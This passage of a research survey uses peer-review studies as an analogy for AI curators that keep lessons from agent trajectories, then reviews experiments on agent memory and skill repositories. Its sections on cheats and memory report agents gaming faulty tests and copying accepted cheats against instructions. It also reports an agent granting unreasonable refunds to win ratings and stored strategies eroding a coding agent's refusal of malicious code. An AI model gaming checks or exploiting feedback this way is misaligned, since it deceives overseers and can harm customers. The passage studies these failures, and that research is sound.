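Less famous journals show the same pattern. Jackson, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011), in *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal*, followed 507 submissions to one journal and found that the papers it published had a citation rate about 45% higher than the rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* reports that papers accepted by a journal of social simulation averaged 34.4 citations, while rejected papers later published in other journals averaged 13.7. Bornmann and Daniel (2010), in *The Usefulness of Peer Review for Selecting Manuscripts for Publication*, judged 78% of a leading chemistry journal's acceptances correct, based on later citations. That figure is the journal's precision and doesn't measure how many good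 submissions it turned away.

The largest test concerns the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where expert committees give each application a percentile score, with 0 the best. The NIH funds applications roughly in that order until the money runs out. Li and Agha (2015), reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, compared the scores of 137,215 funded grants with the research that followed. After they controlled for the field, the year and the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was still associated with 7.3% fewer publications and 14.8% fewer citations. The committees had therefore noticed something that the applicant's record alone would not have shown.

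Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% led to no citations.

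These results are compatible because citations vary widely between grants. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 14.8% fall from that average is about 43 citations, which is a clear difference across thousands of grants but little help to a committee comparing any two of them. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, infer that committees may be able to recognise the top 2% of applications and the weak ones, but cannot rank those in between. The NIH's cut-off usually falls in that middle range.

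### Outstanding work

The best-known result from Siler and colleagues is that the three medical journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers in the study, 12 of them without review. This looks damning, but the journals had accepted only 62 of the 819 papers that eventually appeared anywhere, or about 7.6%. If they had chosen at random, the chance of missing all 14 would have been:

(1 − 0.076)¹⁴ ≈ 0.33

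So the result suggests that the editors were not much better than chance at recognising outstanding papers, though it doesn't show that they were worse. If they had accepted such papers at three times their usual rate, the chance of missing all 14 would have been only about 3%. Even at that rate, they would have rejected more than three-quarters of outstanding papers on average, because a gatekeeper that accepts very little will miss most of the best work unless its judgement is extremely good. The same applies to a curator that keeps only a few lessons from each thousand trajectories.

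Paine and Fox (2018), in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ecology. They asked authors about the history of papers published in 146 journals and got usable answers for 10,580 papers. For each journal, they identified the submissions that later attracted more citations than 90% of the journal's own papers. Editors were 23% as likely to desk-reject these submissions as others, and 41% as likely to reject them after review.

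Ecology journals are also much less strict. By the authors' accounts, the median journal rejected 16% of submissions, while the three medical journals rejected 94%. (Authors under-reported rejections, but not by nearly enough to close that gap.)

Paine and Fox also estimated how often journals reject papers by mistake. Only 3.8% of rejected papers that moved to a less prominent journal later attracted more citations than the median paper in the journal that rejected them. This probably understates the mistakes, since researchers tend to cite prominent journals more. By another measure, 9.2% of rejected papers reached the top tenth of the journal that finally published them. That may overstate the mistakes, because most of these papers had moved to a less prominent journal, where standing out is easier.

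Li and Agha's results also suggest that experts can recognize some of the best work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 22.1% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%, a larger drop than for citations in general. The scores were most informative among the top-rated grants, where lower scores are better. Grants scored near 0 each produced about 0.05 more of these papers than grants scored near 10, a difference about as large as the average number per grant. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was only 0.0004. For screening out work that few people would cite, the committees' scores added no measurable information beyond the applicant's record.

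About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50 and were funded because NIH staff made exceptions. In this small group, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. The staff had evidently found some good applications that the committees had underrated. A second gatekeeper can do this only if it can still see what the first one rejected.

### Unusual work and slow recognition

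An outstanding paper may still be a familiar kind of research. Unusual work poses a different problem, because the gatekeeper has fewer similar cases to compare it with. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) studied what happens to such work, using 661,643 research articles from 2001.

They treated the journals that a paper cites as a rough record of the knowledge it combines. A pair of journals counts as new if no earlier paper, going back to 1980, had cited both. Some new pairs are a bigger leap than others, so the researchers compared the two journals by how often papers cite each of them alongside other journals. This gives a similarity between 0 and 1, and the paper's novelty is a sum over its new pairs:

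novelty = sum of (1 − similarity)

One of their examples is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who put a tissue-slicing device inside an electron microscope to image a block of brain tissue layer by layer. The paper cites 19 journals, which form 171 pairs. Nine pairs were new, each linking a materials science journal to a journal in a field such as neuroscience or physiology. Its novelty score of 5.79 put the paper in the top 1% of its field. It did not enter the most cited 1% of biology papers until 2012, eight years after publication.

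In the full set, 89% of papers had no new pairs. The researchers called a paper highly novel if it was in the top 1% of its field for novelty, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but scored lower. The table compares both groups with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of references and number of authors. Citation counts cover 15 years.

| | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
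|---|---|---|
| Average citations | 3% higher | 16% higher |
| Odds of reaching the most cited 1% | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
| The same, counting only citations from its own field | 11% lower | no clear difference |
| Impact Factor of the journal that published it | 10% lower | 17% lower |

A journal's Impact Factor is the average number of citations its papers receive soon after publication, and many people use it as a measure of prestige. Novel papers appeared in journals with lower Impact Factors than the papers' later influence would suggest. Gatekeepers had some reason to hesitate, though, because highly novel papers also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth.

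Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited 1% in their first two years, but more likely from the fourth year on, and the gap kept growing.

The measure relies partly on hindsight. Wang and colleagues counted a new pair only if a later paper repeated it within three years. This rule removes accidental pairs, but it also removes novel combinations that nobody reused in that time, which could make novelty look more rewarding than it is. They ran further checks on this and similar choices.

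Repositories can have the same timing problem. Hermes Agent archives a skill after a set period without use, and SkillOS rewards its curator for success on the next few related tasks. Both methods would undervalue a lesson that becomes useful months later or on a different kind of task, the way highly novel papers tended to.

### Do reviewers penalise novelty?

The delay does not show that reviewers mark novel work down. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested that possibility more directly in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, using a real grant competition at a US medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to score 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease from 1 to 10. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

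A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. The researchers measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical research. Fitting a straight line to the scores, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than an otherwise similar proposal with the least novelty. But a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

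Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random, but they could not randomize the novelty of the proposals, so their estimate depends on statistical adjustments. They could make these adjustments for only 689 of the scores. They also had no measure of the proposals' actual quality, so very novel proposals may have deserved lower scores on average.

Later studies disagree about how peer review treats novelty. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, examined peer review at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They found that manuscripts citing unusual combinations of journals were more likely to be accepted, even when reviewers were similarly enthusiastic, and saw no sign of conservatism.

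Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) argue in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* that people confuse novelty with risk. They studied 103,164 NIH grant periods between 1980 and 2015 to see which grants were renewed in competition with other applications. More novel grants were more likely to be renewed, while riskier ones were less likely. The table compares the riskiest and safest tenths of grants, using four measures of risk.

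| Measure of risk | Fall in renewal rate (percentage points) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Results were extreme, either very successful or failures | 9.5 | 20.5% |
| Work displaced earlier research instead of building on it | 11.1 | 24.4% |
| Investigator moved away from previous work | 6.9 | 15.2% |
| Topic was unlike those of others in the field | 4.0 | 9.5% |

All these grants had already won funding once, so Azoulay and Greenblatt think the penalty is probably larger among first applications. In their data, it was larger for new investigators and tended to be larger for more novel research. Among the grants that won renewal, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often, which suggests that the committees were too cautious. However, the data are observational and can't establish that risk caused the lower renewal rates.

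*Peer review* (2022) describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Scientists read mock reviews in which the researchers had varied a proposal's risks and weaknesses, and the risks predicted the scientists' scores more strongly than the proposal's strengths did.

Reviewers may mind uncertainty more than novelty, which would reconcile these results. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether an unusual idea will work, while reviewers of a finished manuscript can see the results. A trajectory is more like a manuscript, because the curator can see how the attempt turned out. If the verdict on the attempt is reliable, a curator has less reason than a grant committee to be wary of an unfamiliar method, though it still has to predict whether the method will work on other tasks.

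### What expertise changes

Boudreau and colleagues also examined how close each proposal was to the evaluator's expertise. Evaluators who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. On a finer measure, based on keywords from the evaluators' papers, the most distant evaluators scored proposals about one point higher than the closest. This effect is better established than the novelty penalty because assignment was random, so closeness itself probably caused the lower scores.

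The researchers' explanation is that experts notice more faults in a proposal but not many more merits. Anyone can easily see a proposal's promise, but problems with its methods may be visible only to someone who has used them.

Experts may also rank proposals better. When Boudreau and colleagues ranked the 150 proposals by the scores of the closest evaluators alone, the average proposal moved 32 places from its place in the general ranking. They then adjusted for individual evaluators' habits, such as always scoring low. This should have brought the two rankings closer together if they differed only through noise. Instead they grew further apart, but only for high-quality proposals. The researchers take this as a sign that experts see differences between good proposals that others miss, but they could not confirm it without knowing the proposals' true quality.

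If a stronger curator rejects more trajectories than the weaker one it replaces, it may be finding real faults, so the higher rejection rate alone is not evidence of a new blind spot. The operator would have to check which trajectories it rejects to tell whether it ranks them better or only scores them more harshly.

In the circus industry, creators invent acts and managers decide which ones to put in a show. Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, asked 339 circus professionals to predict how popular new acts would be. More than 13,000 audience members then gave their opinions of the acts (recounted in Roberto, 2016, *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't*).

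Creators predicted the success of other people's acts better than managers did, but they judged their own acts poorly. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes the best judges as people who have spent time generating their own ideas but did not come up with the one being judged. A separate curator may likewise avoid some of the bias of an agent that judges its own work, but a curator too weak to do the task lacks the kind of experience that seems to have helped the creators.

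### What citations leave out

Apart from Berg and Boudreau and colleagues, most of these researchers measured the value of work by citations, which are a crude measure. In *Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a blogger who writes as statsguy objects to the study of the three medical journals because researchers cite papers for many reasons, and groundbreaking work is only one of them. *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), from a European association of science editors, summarizes Siler and colleagues as suggesting that raising the average quality of published papers may increase the risk of rejecting unconventional ones. Statsguy argues that Siler and colleagues had no data to support this, because they counted citations and did not measure how unconventional the papers were. Siler and colleagues acknowledge that the journals may have rejected some papers because those papers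 suited specialist journals better.

Rejection can also affect how often a paper is cited. Authors may improve the paper before they resubmit it, which could increase its citations, but it also comes out later and usually in a less prominent journal, which could reduce them. A rejected paper's citations therefore don't show how many it would have had if the first journal had accepted it.

Researchers have found partial solutions. Paine and Fox compared papers published in the same journal, so that its prestige would affect them equally. Papers that a journal of similar standing had already rejected received 16.3% fewer citations than the median paper submitted first to the journal that published it. Economists often post drafts online, so Card and DellaVigna could track papers whether or not journals accepted them. According to Clancy's *What does peer review know?*, they found that among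 the papers a journal rejected, those with better reviews received more citations. Publication in that journal could not have caused the difference, because it published none of these papers.

Grants are harder to study because the money helps researchers publish. Li and Agha therefore compared only funded grants and could not observe whether the NIH had rejected better ones. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that funded applications cover a narrow range of scores, and that the few funded despite worse scores are not typical of applications with such scores. Before the work begins, applicants also fix some of the problems that reviewers raise. A weak link between scores and citations among funded grants is therefore poor evidence that committees can't judge applications in general.

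Some rejected work is never published. Of the 946 manuscripts that the medical journals rejected, 189 did not appear in another journal. Boudreau and colleagues cite earlier research in which scientists abandoned between a third and a half of their rejected proposals and the research related to them. Much of this work may have been poor, but nobody can tell from citations. Discarded trajectories have the same problem, and a larger share of them is lost because an agent doesn't send them to another curator.

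### Human reviewers and model curators

Human reviewers are usually the peers or seniors of the people they judge. The evaluators in the medical school experiment had published an average of 101 papers, about ten times as many as the applicants. A weak curator is less capable than the agents whose work it judges. If the results for distant evaluators apply to it, it would probably be too generous and miss differences between good pieces of work. The weaker checkers of olympiad proofs did accept nearly every step. But even the most distant evaluators in the medical school experiment were accomplished medical researchers, so the results can't show how someone with far less ability would judge the proposals.

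Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs that evaluators penalize novel proposals out of self-interest and found none. Evaluators did not react unusually to the proposals closest to their own work, and senior and junior evaluators behaved alike. The researchers think it more likely that people misjudge very new ideas because they rely on knowledge of older ones. A model has no career to protect, but it could still make this mistake because its knowledge also comes from past work.

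Wang and colleagues suggest that journals may avoid novel papers because the Impact Factor counts only early citations. The SkillOS training method gives its curator a similar incentive.

The most important difference is that human reviewers disagree with one another. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* reports that several editors of one journal agreed only modestly when they screened the same submissions separately. In the medical school experiment, differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores. This disagreement frustrates authors, but it also gives them another chance. About 35% of the papers in Paine and Fox's survey had been rejected at least once, and their authors had sent them to an average of 2.42 journals. Each rejection delayed publication by about 234 days. The survey covered only papers that were eventually published, but for those papers a mistaken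 rejection caused a delay rather than a permanent loss.

If three journals each have a 70% chance of rejecting an unusual paper and decide independently, the chance that all three reject it is 0.7³, or about 34%. But if a single curator rejects 70% of unusual trajectories because of a fixed preference, it will still reject about 70% after reading them three times. A model's answers vary a little between readings, but its weights and instructions stay the same.

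Disagreement among reviewers can also be useful information. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader found that scientists tend to prefer funding projects on which reviewers disagree, and that this preference is strongest among those who know the subject best. A single curator's verdict doesn't show whether reviewers would disagree.

However, looking for disagreement among evaluators would not have identified the most novel proposals in the medical school experiment. Those proposals scored lower than others, but their scores were no more spread out, so the evaluators seem to have shared the same reservations. Averaging more opinions would not have removed the penalty. A group of AI curators may have the same problem, especially since Goel and colleagues found that capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

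A model curator is much easier to experiment on than a journal. Paine and Fox note that ethical rules prevent researchers from sending one manuscript to several journals at once to compare their decisions. But an operator can give a curator the same trajectory many times, in tidy and messy versions, and see whether its decision changes.

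## Do a curator's blind spots grow as guidance is passed on?

A curator with a fixed preference tends to repeat its mistakes, and the mistakes can grow because its choices influence the trajectories it reads later. When executors follow a stored method, their trajectories resemble it and give the curator little evidence of anything better. Lessons can lose detail each time a curator rewrites them, and rules that suited an old model's limits can remain after an upgrade. Researchers have documented copied errors and lost detail in several experiments, but have hardly tested what happens to a repository after an upgrade. Reliable feedback can stop some of this growth.

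### How stored guidance shapes new experience

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store past attempts and read the most similar ones before each new task. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one classified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. If the stored attempt was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the error, and the software could then store the new attempt as another example.

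The researchers compared four rules for what enters the memory. All four started from the same 100 or 180 examples, and the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The table shows success rates in percent.

| What the memory accepts | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
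| Attempts that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

On the driving tasks, the agent did worse when the language model chose which new memories to keep than when no new memories were added. To see how much the stored errors mattered, the researchers reran the tasks with the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's paths with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when they stored every attempt or let the language model choose, but closed when they stored only good attempts. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also copied what they retrieved.

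These agents read whole attempts, but Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe in *More Memory, Worse Agents* how written lessons could create a similar loop. An agent follows a faulty rule and leaves a trajectory full of faulty actions, and the curator then draws a new faulty rule from that trajectory. Deleting the original rule leaves both the trajectory and the new rule in place.

To look for this loop, the researchers recorded which stored rules the agent had in view during each attempt. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of the six settings, rules that descended from a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged, by as much as 55 points. This doesn't show that the errors were inherited, because a rule about difficult tasks will be linked to failures even if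 it is sound, and its descendants will probably concern the same tasks.

A more controlled comparison tested whether storing guidance is harmful. In both versions, the agent could use old trajectories to write guidance for its current task, but one version then discarded the guidance and the other stored it for later tasks. Discarding it worked better in all four settings. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded guidance and 26.7% when it stored it, while the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 96.0% and 92.7% of the time. Some of the difference may come from clutter, or from advice that suited only its original task, rather than from errors passed from rule to rule.

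*Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) reports that an agent whose memory comes from its own responses gets worse over a long series of tasks, while the same agent with a frozen memory performs consistently. The memory entries also become more alike as the agent adds its own experience. According to the paper's title, operators can't use that similarity as an early warning.

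### Methods that nobody tries again

The loop can also make a false rejection harder to correct. In the invented invoice case, an agent found that a customer's monthly statement gives the open balance, but the curator kept the method of reading 27 pages. Suppose an agent with no skill tries the statement in 1 of every 20 attempts, and the curator has an independent 10% chance of keeping that method each time it sees it. Over 200 attempts, the curator sees the method about ten times and has a 65% chance of keeping it. If the page-reading skill makes the agent try the statement only once in 200 attempts, that chance falls to 10%.

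*APEX* (2026) shows agents settling into a routine in this way. It compared an agent with no memory to one using Reflexion, in which the agent writes reflections on each attempt and reads them before the next. Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash and explored a small maze for 20 rounds. The agent with reflections found a reliable route to a reward of 40 and kept taking it. It never found the reward of 80, which the agent without memory occasionally reached. In three text adventure games, the agent with reflections usually had a higher average score but a lower best score, so an operator who watched only the average would have seen an improvement.

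The agent in that experiment curated for itself, so the cause was not a weak curator. But a separate curator that stored only the reliable route could have the same effect on every executor that read its guidance.

A single overgeneralised conclusion can end a line of inquiry. In an example from *CaliMem* (2026), an agent tries an adjustment called rebalancing and correctly records that performance fell. It then concludes that rebalancing is generally ineffective, so it does not try other versions that might have worked. *ForeDreamer* (2026) describes a system that predicts future events and revises its own guides. All ten guides it developed on one benchmark followed the same general approach, so it had refined one kind of guide without exploring others. *PACEvolve* (2026) attributes this sort of behaviour partly to the models, which tend to persist with a chosen idea even when it brings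 almost no improvement.

### What repeated rewriting loses

A curator may recognise a lesson and still lose it in a later edit. If a lesson has the same chance p of surviving each rewrite, its chance of surviving n rewrites is:

chance of survival = pⁿ

If a lesson has a probability p = 0.95 of surviving each rewrite, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten. With p = 0.80, that chance drops to 11%. A curator that rewrites its notes every night and keeps 95% of the lessons each time will lose about half of them in two weeks.

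Repeated rewriting can also turn a modest blind spot into a large one. Suppose a repository starts with 100 ordinary lessons and 100 unusual ones, and the curator keeps 99% of the ordinary lessons and 80% of the unusual ones at each rewrite. After ten rewrites, about 90 ordinary lessons and 11 unusual ones remain.

The loss can also be sudden. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that rewrote its entire memory after each task on the AppWorld benchmark. After 60 steps, the memory had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any memory. The paper's own system, ACE, keeps lessons as separate items and uses ordinary software to merge changes, so no single edit can shorten everything. SkillOS also edits skills one at a time,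 so a bad edit damages only one skill, but a skill can still lose detail each time the curator updates it.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles it had already solved without memory, and had it update a set of written lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth pass through the puzzles, it solved only 52.6% of them with those lessons. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. The solutions were correct both times, so the repeated small updates must have caused the drop. GPT-5.4 had solved these puzzles without any lessons, so the updated lessons were misleading it and not just missing detail.

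Choosing puzzles that a model has already solved makes its performance without memory look better than it is. A larger test avoids this problem if we compare only the scores achieved with memory. On 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 55.1% after one pass of updates to 38.5% after ten.

The researchers also tested a weak curator taking over from a strong one. GPT-5.4 first wrote lessons for household tasks, then the much smaller GPT-5-nano updated them in batches, using the same collection of trajectories. All three executors using the lessons, which were small Qwen models, did worse as the updates continued, sometimes dropping sharply from one test to the next. The experiment shows that starting with good guidance doesn't prevent a later decline. It doesn't show how much of the decline came from the change of curator, because GPT-5.4 might also have damaged its own lessons by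 continuing to update them.

More capable models also had this problem when they managed their own memory. The table shows their accuracy on new puzzles, in percent.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

The best score is the highest of several measurements, so luck probably makes the drop after it look larger than it was. Still, only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above its score without memory.

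Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. Models combine lessons from tasks that only look alike, drop the conditions under which a lesson applies, and fit lessons too closely to a narrow run of examples. In the invoice skill, the instruction to request another page if a page holds exactly 50 invoices could become "always check for more pages". The new version sounds equally sensible but leaves out when the executor should stop.

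More frequent updates did no harm in Lei and colleagues' tests, but each task family had only three learning tasks, too few for small losses to accumulate.

### Old guidance after an upgrade

Guidance written around an old model's limits stays in place when a better model arrives. In WikiSkill, the small model's workarounds limited Gemini's performance on spreadsheets. If Gemini kept using those skills, its new trajectories would be full of short commands and small diagnostic steps. Even a strong curator reading them would see little evidence that Gemini can write one script for the whole task.

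This is an inference, because Tang and colleagues gave Gemini a finished set of skills and did not continue curating. A direct test would let a repository grow under one model, replace the executor with a stronger one, continue for several hundred tasks, and compare the result with the same stronger executor starting from an empty repository. Nobody seems to have published such a test. EASE's curator adapts to its executor but always started with an empty repository. When GPT-5-nano took over GPT-5.4's lessons, a weaker model replaced the curator, but the executors stayed the same.

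Software changes raise a similar problem. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that most research tests skills in a fixed environment, so it doesn't show whether they stay valid after a new release. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, already distributes skills to help agents work on its code.

Outdated guidance does not always cause visible failures. Suppose the billing company changes its tool to return all 1,320 invoices at once. An executor following the invoice skill still requests pages until one has fewer than 50 invoices, so it requests a second, empty page every time. The total is correct, so no failure prompts the curator to revise the skill. Archiving unused skills, as Hermes Agent does, would not help either, because executors would open this one whenever they had to total invoices.

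### When a curator records a cheat

An executor can pass a test by cheating, for example by writing a program that returns the test's expected answer without solving the problem. A curator that sees only that the test passed may record the cheat as a method. Most harmful guidance lowers the success rate, so an operator might notice it. A recorded cheat can raise the measured success rate, and an acceptance rule like WikiSkill's, which keeps any change that improves the score, would then keep it.

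*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows how a single success can teach an agent a bad rule. The study simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past attempts and the customers' ratings. Its behaviour stayed safe until round 60, when it abruptly worsened. The logs recorded that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. A curator that measured success by ratings would have had good reason to keep that trajectory.

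The researchers also gave seven leading models invented histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a questionable shortcut had usually earned good feedback. The models made unsafe choices in an average of 71.8% of cases with these histories and in none without memory. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least, so a capable executor may still follow a bad precedent. However, the researchers wrote the histories to tempt the models, and ordinary records would contain fewer such shortcuts.

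Guidance can weaken an agent's safeguards even when it comes from legitimate work. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B fix ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarise its strategies. When given those strategies, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4% with no memory at all. Any long list of coding advice might have had some of this effect, since the study compared the strategies only with no memory. But a curator that checked only whether each strategy was useful would have had no reason to reject them.

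Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among peer agents that can see one another's work, with no curator between them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that an operator might well choose as a cheap curator, in most of the 17 experiments. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told the agent to report a task it could not complete as specified.

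When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a separate experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission to cheat and a working method for doing so.

Another experiment added a reviewer, also Luna, to test whether it could stop cheating from spreading. The reviewer read the submitted code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a cheap model can recognise cheating when it has to check for it and can read the code itself. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. This matters for curators that record failures as warnings, because a detailed description of a forbidden shortcut also explains how to take it.

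The result closest to the curator's situation is more encouraging. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The notes apparently passed on little of the tendency to cheat. However, the second problem was new, and a skill for one specific kind of task might preserve the cheat in more detail. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat stored in shared memory would have lasting effects.

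### When mistakes get corrected

Mistakes do not always accumulate. Xiong and colleagues found that agents improved over time when their memory accepted only attempts that matched the known answer. Deleting stored attempts when the tasks they were retrieved for had gone badly on average raised success further, from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. But when a language model judged how the tasks had gone, the same rule lowered success on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. The researchers explain that the judge lacked enough knowledge of the tasks, and its judgments sometimes led the system to delete useful examples.

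Some systems, such as the one in *SkillCommit* (2026), verify a proposed update before it can replace an established skill. Others judge a skill after it has been used. *Homer* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about long videos and retires a skill when the success rate on questions that use it falls below the overall average. Every skill for general-knowledge questions fell below that average. The skills may have been useless, or the questions may have been harder than the rest. A system that compares all skills with one average can discard guidance that helps with difficult work, which would create a new blind spot.

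A strong reviewer can also improve a repository. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's success on shopping tasks rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened each new skill before storage. But success fell from 56.0% to 44.0% when they added the approved skills to the system that normally writes advice for each task and then discards it.

Executors sometimes resist bad guidance. In another of their tests, Qwen3-Coder-Next attempted 30 AppWorld tasks with deliberately wrong skills and succeeded on 20% of them, compared with 23% without skills and 40% with correct ones. The gap between wrong skills and no skills is about one task, which could be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 was more resistant in Vaid's experiments, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown an accepted cheat. Telling an agent to treat its memories only as references also helps. In the tests by Shao and colleagues,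 this raised the refusal rate for malicious code from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Most of these corrections depend on a failed attempt, a low score or a visibly bad instruction. Overlooking the monthly statement causes none of these, because executors that read 27 pages of invoices still get the right total every time. Feedback on success or failure would therefore never lead the curator to look for a better method.

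## How can a curator's blind spots be found and reduced?

To find a missed lesson such as the monthly statement, someone has to look at what the curator threw away. Most published methods take the easier step of testing the skills the curator wants to keep, which is useful but mainly catches false admissions.

### Testing a skill before it enters the repository

*Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (Shang and Yang, 2026) treats each new skill as a hypothesis that a test could refute. Its method, HDSO, requires no training. The curator reads trajectories from ALFWorld's household tasks and proposes up to eight skills at a time. It must state for each skill what the skill should change, when it applies, what could go wrong and what result would count against it. It must also cite a success and a failure on the same type of task, because a failure alone doesn't show that the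 proposed rule would do better.

The executor then attempts the same tasks with and without the new skill. Each of the three stages includes target tasks that the skill should help with and guardrail tasks outside its scope to check for harm.

| Stage | Target tasks | Guardrail tasks | Guardrail losses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small screening | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium screening | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Confirmation | 32 | 12 | 1 |

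At every stage, the skill must raise the success rate by at least 5 percentage points. The curator also reviews the paired runs before a skill enters the repository. Rejected skills stay in a ledger that records why they failed, so the curator can narrow a promising idea or avoid proposing a bad one again.

Only tasks with different results in the two runs say anything about the skill. Let b be the number of tasks that the executor solves only with the skill, and c the number that it solves only without it. If the skill makes no difference, each of these tasks is like a coin toss, and the chance of a result at least this favourable is:

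p = probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses

With four wins and no losses, p = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. Researchers usually require 0.05 or less, so even a perfect result on the first stage's four target tasks would miss that threshold. Shang and Yang record p for each test but don't require any particular value.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the three stages work together. Suppose that with a useless skill, 10% of all tasks change from failure to success and another 10% change from success to failure, purely because the executor's results vary between runs. With a useful skill, 20% change from failure to success and 10% change from success to failure, so the success rate rises by 10 points.

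| | Useless skill | Useful skill |
|---|---|---|
| Passes small screening | 26% | 45% |
| Passes medium screening | 33% | 58% |
| Passes confirmation | 28% | 71% |
| Passes all three | 2% | 19% |

The figures assume new tasks at each stage and leave out the guardrails and the curator's review. Under these assumptions, the stages reject nearly all useless skills but also four out of five useful ones. More tasks in the early stages would help, but a skill that goes through all three stages already needs 124 runs.

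*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) gives an idea of how much testing stricter evidence requires. It describes an exam designed to pass a useless skill at most 5% of the time. In one example, a helpful skill passed after 272 task variants. The exam ends after 600 variants if the skill still hasn't passed.

### Which curators produced useful skills

Shang and Yang tried HDSO with several pairs of models. The table gives success rates in percent.

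| Curator | Executor | No skills | Result with HDSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-27B | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | 61.7 | proposals were too narrow, or covered what the executor already did |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-8B | 40.5 | early gains shrank or reversed in medium screening |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3 | one narrow skill passed, with no overall gain |
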